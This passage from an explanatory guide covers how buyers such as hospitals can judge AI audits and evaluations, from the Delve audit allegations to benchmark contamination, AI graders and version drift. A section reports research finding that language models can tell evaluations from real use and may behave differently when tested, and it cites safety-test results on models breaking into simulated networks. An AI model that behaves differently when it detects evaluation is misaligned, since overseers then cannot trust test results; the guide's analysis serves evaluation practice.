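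The accusation is based on a leaked spreadsheet of links to Delve customers' audit reports. In December 2025 several hundred customers learned by email that the spreadsheet had been open to the public. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, analysed the files with people from other customers and counted 494 SOC 2 reports. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them, and a sentence with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. The 259 Type II reports all contained the same conclusion, with the same word missing, that the auditor could not test the control for security incidents because none had occurred. All 259 also recorded no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers. Some files contained test results and an auditor's opinion before the customer had described its own systems.

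Anyone with the files can repeat those counts. To explain them, DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without real testing. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that more than 99% of Delve's customers went to just two audit firms over six months.

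Delve's chief executive told customers that the claims were false, that their reports were valid and that the spreadsheet had linked to drafts. According to *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, Delve also said that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions, that the supposedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates, and that customers could choose their own auditors.

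The shared sentences prove little by themselves, because companies on one platform adopt the same policies and accountants reuse wording. The identical results are harder to explain. If each of the 259 companies had a 95% chance of losing no customers during its review period, the chance that none of them lost any would be about one in 600,000 (0.95²⁵⁹). Even at 99% each, which seems generous for start-ups, it would be about 7%. But if the files were drafts with placeholder text, the results weren't findings yet, and the question is whether the auditors did their own tests and rewrote the results before signing. DeepDelver alleges that they didn't. Even in drafts, prefilled results reflect badly on Delve, because the auditor is supposed to design the tests and reach the conclusions.

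Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, parted ways with it in early April. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve blamed the leak on a malicious actor who had posed as a customer. Delve's chief executive apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth and promised a new network of auditors, with free repeat audits for all customers. Analytics Drift, a technology news site, reported that as of 4 April the AICPA had made no ruling and there was no federal health-privacy enforcement or securities investigation. The public evidence at that point was an anonymous accusation, leaked files and a denial, and no court, regulator or professional body had made a finding.

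A buyer could have caught some of this, whoever is right about the rest. By DeepDelver's account, quite a few large customers never opened the report. Others asked for the documents behind it, such as the results of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. DeepDelver's company had run only an automated scan, could not answer honestly, and lost several deals. This is only one anonymous company's story, but it suggests that asking for a single underlying document is a good way to check a report.

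The price was another warning. Delve's offer to the same company fell from $15,000 to $6,000, and the lower price included ISO/IEC 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. That works out to at most $30 an hour for skilled security testing. A buyer can ask the vendor what it paid for certification.

IANS advises checking the audit firm's "AICPA accreditation status", whether it has a physical presence in the US, how many clients it audits a year and whether it does business with the platform. The AICPA doesn't accredit audit firms, so the buyer should look for a state licence and a peer review instead. The buyer can also compare the report with public news. If the report records no changes in key staff during months when the vendor announced a new head of security, the buyer should ask for an explanation.

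No single buyer, though, could have noticed that 493 reports shared a sentence, because each saw only one report, under a confidentiality agreement. The leaker in this case could see the pattern because they had hundreds of reports to compare.

### Evidence from website seals and factory audits

Two studies from outside AI give a better idea of what happens when vendors pay for their own assessment. Benjamin Edelman (2011), in *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results*, examined privacy seals, which are badges that websites buy to reassure visitors. He checked which of about half a million popular sites, drawn from an internet provider's records, were certified by TRUSTe, then a leading seller of seals. He then compared the sites' ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically signed up at sites with new email addresses and downloaded their software to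 check for spam and spyware. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others.

Edelman's explanation is that the seal attracted sites that were already dubious, because they had more to gain from a badge than well-known sites did, and TRUSTe checked too little to keep them out. A rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was harder to get, went to sites that were slightly more trustworthy than average. His measure is imperfect, because TRUSTe certified privacy practices while SiteAdvisor tested for spam and harmful downloads, which only partly overlap. Nearly 95% of the TRUSTe-certified sites passed, so the seal was no proof of bad conduct, but those sites were still less trustworthy on average than sites without it. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission said that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly recheck of its customers more than 1,000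 times.

The second study is a randomised trial, so it is much stronger evidence about payment. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each factory there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. The researchers put about half of 473 factories under a new system for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

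Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from removing bad auditors.

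A hospital can't tell from the trial which change produced the result, because the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once. Pollution is also easier to audit than an AI product. Emissions from a factory chimney have a legal limit and an engineer can measure them again a week later, but nobody has set a legal limit for wrong drugs in clinical notes. Still, a second assessor could compare a random sample of notes with their recordings, which is close to what the engineers did in Gujarat.

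### Proposals for better assessors

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading model developers. The level shows how much the auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Can anyone do it yet? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Yes; it matches the best current practice |
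| AAL-2 | More about company-wide risk, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More still, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | No |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

The levels would be useful to a hospital because "independently audited" could describe an audit at any of them. They also show that even the best audit of a model today would not uncover a determined deception. But the levels grade how deep an audit goes, not what it covers. A hospital could not learn from a deep audit of a developer's protection against theft whether the model recommends the wrong drugs.

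Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and industry. They propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also call for an accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from more auditing, though a body with the power to revoke accreditation would also be a threat to them.

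The paper is less specific about how audits should be paid for. It calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and asks companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund checks on audit quality. An evaluation clearinghouse could put the Gujarat design into practice. Developers or vendors would pay into a common fund, and a neutral office would assign the evaluator, pay it a fixed fee and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. If the office also kept the reports, it could notice when hundreds had the same results.

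*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry body that polices American stockbrokers. Such a body could help with expertise, but the companies being tested would have a strong influence over it.

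Legislators have considered licensing evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from a US civil-liberties group, describes proposals for "independent verification organizations" that would certify models against specified claims or requirements. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private certifiers and revoke the designation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a subtitle on independent verification. A discussion draft has no legal force, so a vendor that describes its evaluator as licensed should be able to name the authority that issued the licence.

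The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) starts with individual assessors. It sets out plans for a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as steps towards professional certification or registration, along with an £11 million fund for new assessment methods. This is cheaper and quicker than licensing firms, but it wouldn't change who pays the assessor. Lack of skill also wasn't the problem in Gujarat, where the auditors already knew how to measure chimney emissions correctly.

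### What the White House accord leaves open

The most prominent promise of outside audits is the accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later reports. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page text, it calls for four layers of control:

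1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including risks of cyberattack and of biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it, and "morally binding" was Trump's own description. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

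In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying each company "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

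Desai criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Under the terms as reported, a company could hire a firm that had designed its controls, limit the audit to a few of them and send the result only to its own board, and none of the four layers would require it to show customers anything.

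If these audits go well, they could provide outside evidence about the model developer, which the hospital's folder lacks. From January the hospital can ask its vendor whether the developer signed the accord, which auditor it hired, what the auditor may examine and whether customers will see a summary. The hospital probably won't learn much about clinical notes, because the accord mainly covers hacking, weapons and models that act outside their instructions.

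### Cost, capacity, capture and false comfort

Good audits are expensive, and Desai concedes that a costly process would shut out smaller developers. The suggested answer is to match the depth of the audit to the risk, which seems right but incomplete. A tool that drafts appointment reminders doesn't need as much scrutiny as a note-writing assistant. But small companies under pressure to produce a SOC 2 report are likely to buy the cheapest and fastest one, and a rule that made more certificates compulsory without paying for better checks could lead more companies to do the same. Hospitals could share the cost of an assessor they chose themselves, though Ontario's list of AI scribes shows that buyers can run a poor evaluation too.

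The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because the state had a pool of capable auditors, but few organisations can examine a leading AI model in depth. If only three can, and two already work for the developer, only one is left to assign. The December dates also gave the six companies just four weeks to hire an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia, and that governments protect good-faith auditors from legal threats. These measures would help over some years but won't do much by the end of this one.

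An overseer can also be influenced by the industry it oversees, especially if that industry supplies most of the experts and money. Requiring government approval of the overseer's standards reduces that risk but opens the standards to political influence. The Gujarat trial is somewhat reassuring because choosing auditors by lot, fixing their fees and repeating measurements leave the overseer less discretion to abuse, though someone still has to run the draw honestly and act on bad results.

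The most worrying objection for a hospital is that a certificate may give false comfort. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people", citing New York City's law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose narrow scope seems to have made it less effective. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) found that 18 of the 391 employers they examined in the city had posted an audit report. The law let employers decide whether their own tools were covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it. The center adds in its companion survey, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), that even a perfectly independent assessor may struggle, because it is notoriously hard to build a test that reliably measures what the assessor wants to know.

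Supporters of auditing reply that clear levels, published scopes and expiry conditions would stop readers from mistaking a narrow finding for a broad one. These details would help the buyers who asked Delve's customer for its penetration test, but not those who ticked a box without opening the report.

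## Judging whether the underlying evaluation was sound

Suppose the vendor answers the hospital's letter with a full evaluation report. An outside evaluator, whose independence the hospital has already checked, ran the note-writing assistant on 300 recorded consultations and found no note with the wrong drug. This may be an excellent result, but a hospital that produces 50,000 notes a year could still have the wrong drug in about 500 of them, even if the evaluator did everything properly. If the evaluator didn't, the number could be much higher. The hospital can check how the evaluation was done in the report's pages on method.

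### What a full report contains

Kim provides a template for such reports, modelled on accountants' reports. It starts with the purpose and scope: the system, the date, the people the assessors interviewed, and the documents, data and code they reviewed. The opinion follows, with a rating from 1 to 4 for the whole system and for each of five stages of its life, from the decision to build it to monitoring in use. The rest gives the basis for the opinion, a score for each item within a stage, and recommended improvements. Assessors score the process (whether the team planned a proper test) separately from the outcome (whether the test was any good).

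A rating of 1 means that the assessors didn't get enough access to judge, and reporting that is more honest than leaving the item out. One weak stage lowers the overall rating, so a vendor can't make up for poor testing with good paperwork. But the thresholds are lenient. A system can earn an overall 3, for "adequate compliance with baseline expert expectations", even if its test had only a basic plan and a loosely defined method. A calculated sample size is expected only from the next score up. The template also has no place for test results, so the hospital should look for an annex with the number of test cases, the number and kind of failures, the scoring instructions and a few failed notes in full.

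Kim tried the method on two real systems. At a large private firm, four people who had worked on a document-tagging tool said in interviews that managers had pushed for it to show that the business was doing something with AI. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and the designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The tool never went into use. At a public agency, someone who worked with a tool for allocating housing assistance wanted concrete information about its effects but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had developed that tool, leaving gaps in what people could remember about it.

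These findings are useful, and an accuracy test would have missed them. But Kim collected no performance data or documentation from either system, so under the template's own rules both should probably have received a rating of 1. A hospital that received such a report would learn a lot about how the vendor makes decisions but nothing about wrong-drug errors.

### Whether the test measured the harm

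Evaluators can't measure safety directly. They choose a task and a scoring rule and treat the score as a stand-in for safety, often a poor one. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) from leading AI conferences. Only 53.4% came with evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, which are the ones a vendor is likely to use. A cautious buyer might be surprised if those tests were better, and nothing in the review suggests that they are.

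The scoring rule can matter as much as the task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of difficult published cases, which typically run to about 1,080 words. The model "solved" 42% of them when the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in its list of ten, but only 12% when just its first choice counted. A test of clinical notes could have the same fault if it passes a note for mentioning the right drug, even when the note also names a wrong one.

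A good report defines failure in terms a doctor would accept, such as any drug, dose or allergy in the note that differs from what the doctor said. It counts omissions and inventions separately and sorts them by severity. A bad report gives a "quality score" of 94%, which suggests that nobody decided which errors matter. A vendor that quotes its model's score on bar exam questions gives a law firm similarly weak evidence, because the firm needs to know how often the research assistant invents a case.

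### Where the test cases came from

If the test cases were public, the model may have seen them and their answers during training, which is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several causes, including copied benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, and deliberate inclusion to raise scores. Paraphrased questions can also give the answers away, and filters that look for matching text miss them.

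*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a simple check for leaked test questions. The researchers gave four public base models (models without later training as assistants) a few solved questions and a new one, then let them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same tests, with the correct answers, that had not been in its input. It reproduced 96% of one coding test and 80% of a set of school maths problems. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first of the four models to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway, but the check would also have missed paraphrases because it counted only complete matches.

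Deliberate contamination has a similar effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that mixing six benchmarks into a small model's training data raised its average score on them from 42.5% to 53.3%.

Even a famous test can be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that every leading model the company checked could reproduce solutions or exact wording from some tasks in this popular coding test. Reviewers also found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they audited, often because the scoring rejected correct solutions. They had picked tasks that one model kept failing, so the share among all 500 tasks is probably lower. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*,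 after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

New recordings avoid most of these problems. But a vendor that received the 300 recordings in advance could have adjusted its templates until every note passed, which would be almost as bad as a leak. One way to detect this is to change the cases slightly and see whether the score falls. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the success rate of one model, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on modified versions of 89 familiar coding tasks, though the changes may also have made some tasks harder.

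For a bank buying a tool that reads annual reports, *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) provides an example of a good answer. The test's creator kept the source reports, questions and answers off the public web until releasing the test, and the later study compared models with different training dates to look for remaining leaks. A weak answer is the name of a well-known benchmark with no date and no check for leaks, which usually means the vendor used whatever evidence was easiest to get.

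### Whether the model recognised the test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested, even if it has never seen the test before. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Newer models from the same company did better than older ones. Because the researchers asked the models outright, the scores don't show whether models think about this unprompted or act on it.

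The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's awareness of being tested. Its safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied from model to model. The same paper cites work in which adding or removing a model's explicit remarks about a test had at most small effects on its answers. A model that makes no such remarks may still recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones internally. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition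 Drift in Language Models* (2026).

The risk that a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested is probably minor for the note-writing assistant, which has no obvious reason to recognise drug names more accurately in a test. A bigger worry there is that actors speak more clearly than patients. Test detection matters more for a school chatbot that should refuse harmful requests, or for an agent that places orders. For these systems, a good report compares behaviour in the test with a sample of real use and states how easily the model could tell the two apart. If the evaluator never considered whether the model could detect the test, a good safety score may apply only to tests.

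### Who or what graded the answers

Someone has to compare the 300 notes with the recordings, and evaluators increasingly give this job to another language model. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such graders in health care, describes one that scored summaries of patient records in 22 seconds each, while doctors took about ten minutes. At those speeds, 300 notes would take doctors about 50 hours and the grader less than two. The grader's scores were close to the doctors', with an intraclass correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

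*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that AI graders' agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. Agreement can also vary within a task. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to questions about eye problems, an AI grader and a senior specialist agreed well on accuracy, with a kappa of 0.79, but reached only 0.44 on completeness. (A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.) Completeness is hard for people to judge too, since the specialist and a junior doctor reached 0.57. Low agreement on completeness is a serious weakness when grading clinical notes, since most of Ontario's AI scribes left out key details.

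The choice of grader alone can change the result. When Buckley and colleagues had three leading models grade the same answers with the same scoring guide, the average scores they gave differed by up to 17 percentage points. Using several graders doesn't necessarily help. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI graders were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on a set of 50 answers. Human graders need checking too. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a panel of AI graders matched the main expert panels better than a second human panel did, although the second panel rescored only 30 cases.

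It is less clear whether AI graders favour their own model's work. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* found that GPT-4 preferred messages from an assistant built on GPT-4 to messages from clinicians. Graders from other companies also preferred the assistant's messages, so the bias may be towards AI writing in general. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic favouritism. An evaluator can easily reduce the risk by choosing a grader from a company other than the one that made the model being tested.

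*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports its grader's reliability well. Trained annotators repeated 3,864 of the grader's judgements and agreed with 95.4% of them, and the paper breaks the figure down by language, task and type of judgement. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends a similar breakdown, with an AI grader checked against doctors separately for each criterion.

High agreement between a grader and doctors can mislead when errors are rare. If 2% of notes contain a wrong drug, a grader that passes every note will agree with the doctors 98% of the time. The hospital should ask how many known errors the grader caught. An evaluator can find out by planting 100 wrong drugs in otherwise correct notes and counting how many the grader flags.

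### What access the evaluator had

An evaluator that lets vendors run the recordings themselves, as Ontario did, can't tell whether the vendors corrected the notes by hand. The evaluator would do much better to use an ordinary customer account, with recordings the vendor has never heard.

Brundage and colleagues describe the access an evaluator has at each of their assurance levels for audits of model developers. At the lowest level, the evaluator queries several versions of a model from outside and can switch some safety filters on and off, usually over a few weeks to a few months. At the next level, the evaluator also interviews staff across the company, reads internal records and repeats a sample of the company's own tests to verify them. A product evaluator could repeat tests on a smaller scale by rerunning 30 of the vendor's own test cases.

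An audit that correctly assesses one part of a product can still be wrong about the whole product. The hospital should therefore prefer an evaluator that tested the finished notes from outside to one that studied the model alone in depth. A good report also lists what the evaluator asked for and did not get. Without that list, the hospital can't tell whether the vendor cooperated fully or the evaluator didn't ask for much.

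### How many trials the evaluator ran

Now take the clean result at face value: 300 notes, no wrong drugs. Let *p* be the true share of notes with a wrong drug. Each note is free of the error with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent notes are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As *p* rises, a clean result becomes less likely. By convention, the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one at which that probability falls to 5%:

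(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean notes, the ceiling is 3/300, or 1%, which is about 500 wrong drugs in 50,000 notes. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the ceiling to 50 wrong drugs, the evaluator would need 3,000 clean notes. One failure among the original 300 would raise the ceiling to about 1.6%, or nearly 800 wrong drugs.

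The rule assumes that the notes are independent and resemble the ones the hospital will produce. Suppose the evaluator wrote 30 scripts and recorded each one ten times with slightly different wording. If the assistant gets all ten versions of a script right or all ten wrong, the evaluator has effectively run 30 tests, and the ceiling is 3/30, or 10%.

Versions of the same script usually give partly correlated results. A common approximation adjusts for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions per script and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. With ten versions and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 300 notes give about as much information as 55 independent ones. If no test failed, readers can't estimate *ρ* from the results, so a cautious reader should count scripts rather than recordings.

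A careless grader also weakens the result. If the grader misses half of the wrong drugs, the measured failure rate is half the true rate, so the upper limit on the true rate doubles.

| What lies behind "no failures in 300 notes" | Ceiling on the failure rate | Possible wrong drugs in 50,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated consultations, perfect grader | 1% | 500 |
| 300 unrelated consultations, grader catches half of the errors | 2% | 1,000 |
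| 30 scripts in ten versions, *ρ* = 0.5, perfect grader | 5.5% | 2,750 |
| 30 scripts in ten versions that pass or fail together, perfect grader | 10% | 5,000 |

Padding of this kind is a common risk. Bean and colleagues found that 47.5% of the benchmarks they reviewed used synthetic examples to increase their size, and warned that such examples may not be representative. Careful researchers can also overlook that judgements are grouped. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* reports a margin of error of 0.66 percentage points either way, calculated as if all 3,864 judgements were independent. They came from only 216 sessions, so the true margin is probably wider.

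A good report gives the number of distinct situations the evaluator tested and a range for the failure rate. If a report cites "thousands of tests" without explaining how they differ, the evaluator may have used a program to reword a few dozen situations.

### Which results are missing

Suppose 1% of an AI tool's notes contain a wrong drug. A vendor that runs one 300-note test has about a 5% chance of finding none. If it runs ten such tests on different recordings, the chance that at least one shows no wrong drugs rises to about 40%, and the vendor could publish only that test without stating anything false.

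Exclusions can have the same effect. The evaluator may have dropped 40 of the original 340 recordings for poor sound, even though recordings from the emergency department will also have poor sound. Brundage and colleagues note that model developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their confidential information. A vendor that commissions its own evaluation can have similar influence.

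The best protection is a test plan that the evaluator wrote and dated before the first run. The report should then account for every run, product version and excluded case, with reasons. Some exclusions are sensible, such as leaving out a corrupted file. A report that lists no failures, exclusions or limitations is more likely to be incomplete than to describe a perfect product.

### When the vendor supplies only a summary

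Many hospitals will never see the full report. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and companies to publish summarised or redacted versions, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators receive the whole document. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the test cases would spoil them for the next evaluation.

If the evaluator wrote the summary, the hospital can conclude that an evaluation took place on the stated date and with the stated scope, and that the evaluator reached the stated opinion. If the vendor wrote it, the hospital should ask the evaluator to confirm it. The hospital can't infer a failure rate from either version unless it includes the numbers. "No critical errors in extensive testing" could refer to only 20 recordings, in which case the true rate of critical errors could still be as high as about 15%.

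The hospital can ask for half a page more: the number of distinct consultations, the number of failures and what counted as one, the share of planted errors the grader caught, the product version, and the runs and cases the evaluator left out. None of this would expose a patient, a trade secret or a reusable test question. If the vendor still refuses, it could let one of the hospital's clinicians read the full report under a confidentiality agreement. If it won't do that either, the hospital should record the assistant's error rate as unknown and give the summary no weight when deciding how closely doctors must check the notes.

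## Checking that the product in use is the one that was evaluated

Suppose the hospital is satisfied with the evaluation of 300 notes. The evaluator tested version 4.1 of the assistant in May 2026. The hospital goes live in December with version 4.3, which uses a newer model and rewritten templates. The May result may still be true of version 4.1, but the hospital's doctors will be using version 4.3.

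### How the tested and delivered products differ

Even if the version numbers match, the product in use may differ from the one that was evaluated, because parts of it can change while the displayed number stays the same.

| What differs | Example for the note-writing assistant | Who usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer retires the tested model and the vendor moves to its successor | Developer and vendor |
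| Compression | The company hosting the model stores its numbers less precisely to save memory and money | The host, and perhaps nobody else |
| Instructions | The vendor tells the model to write shorter notes, and it starts to leave out allergies | Vendor |
| Document sources | The assistant checks drug names against a different list | Whoever connected the list |
| Further training | The vendor trains the model on notes that other customers corrected | Vendor |
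| Safeguards | The evaluator had a warning for doubtful drug names switched on, and the hospital has it off | Vendor and the hospital's administrator |
| Reasoning effort | The vendor has the model work for less time on each note to cut costs | Vendor and host |

The last of these is now a separate research topic. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit whether a provider delivers the reasoning effort it charges for.

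A product can change without its maker intending it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok, the chatbot on X, got a version with altered instructions. Grok's maker blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third. In the same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company noticed. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

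Many other changes are improvements, so the hospital shouldn't try to freeze the product. It needs to know when the product has changed and whether the old evaluation still applies.

### Why the tested configuration matters

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute ran the model with its safeguards against hacking switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the results may be less alarming than they look for a bank whose vendor builds on this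 model.

All three conditions make the model look more dangerous than the public version would be against a well-defended company. Switching off the safeguards was sensible because the institute wanted to measure what the model can do. A vendor's test is more likely to understate the risk. If an evaluator tests a school chatbot with every filter on, but the school's accounts come with one filter off, the chatbot will look safer in the report than it is in class. A buyer should ask whether each difference it finds would make the product look safer or more dangerous than it is.

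The institute's earlier tests show that a product's name is not enough to identify the version that was evaluated. The AI Security Institute reported that the first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the model) with the same name completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With ten attempts each, a gap that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time, but the newer checkpoint also solved a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

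### Version identifiers and change logs

The easiest check is for the hospital to email the vendor and ask for the model's full dated name, who hosts it and at what precision, the version of the instructions and templates, the document sources, and the safeguard and effort settings. The hospital then compares the answer with the evaluation report and asks for a dated log of every change since the evaluation. Developers often sell a "pinned" version, whose name should always refer to the same model, alongside a general name that switches to each new release. A vendor that uses the general name can't promise that the model will stay the same from month to month.

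The answer proves only what the vendor said, and the vendor may be honestly mistaken. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve a model, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints changed, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host.

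The 2026 study by the same group found persistent changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One of them was confirmed by a public change log, where a vendor could have read that the host Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice its size. The 53 endpoints were cheap, so a vendor with an expensive contract may well see fewer unexpected changes, but it should still be able to say how it would detect one.

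### Rerunning a fixed set of cases

The hospital can also look for changes itself. Before the assistant goes live, staff record 100 scripted consultations, run them through it and keep the notes. After each update, they run the same recordings again, and a clinician compares the drugs, doses, allergies and findings in the new notes with those in the old ones. Using scripts avoids the privacy problems of recording real patients, and the hospital knows what the notes should say because it wrote the scripts.

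The wording of the notes will differ even if nothing has changed. For *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of the same two models, with deliberate randomness turned off. The answers never matched exactly. The hospital should therefore run the set twice before the first update to see how much the notes vary without one, and compare the facts in the notes rather than the wording.

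This check catches large failures, such as a new template that drops allergies from every note, but it is poor at catching small ones. If an update raised the share of notes with a wrong drug from 1% to 3%, the hospital would expect three bad notes in 100 instead of one. But at the old rate, three or more bad notes would turn up by chance about 8% of the time, so the result would be hard to interpret. Difficult scripts, such as those with two drug names that sound alike, help because a slightly worse assistant will fail on them first.

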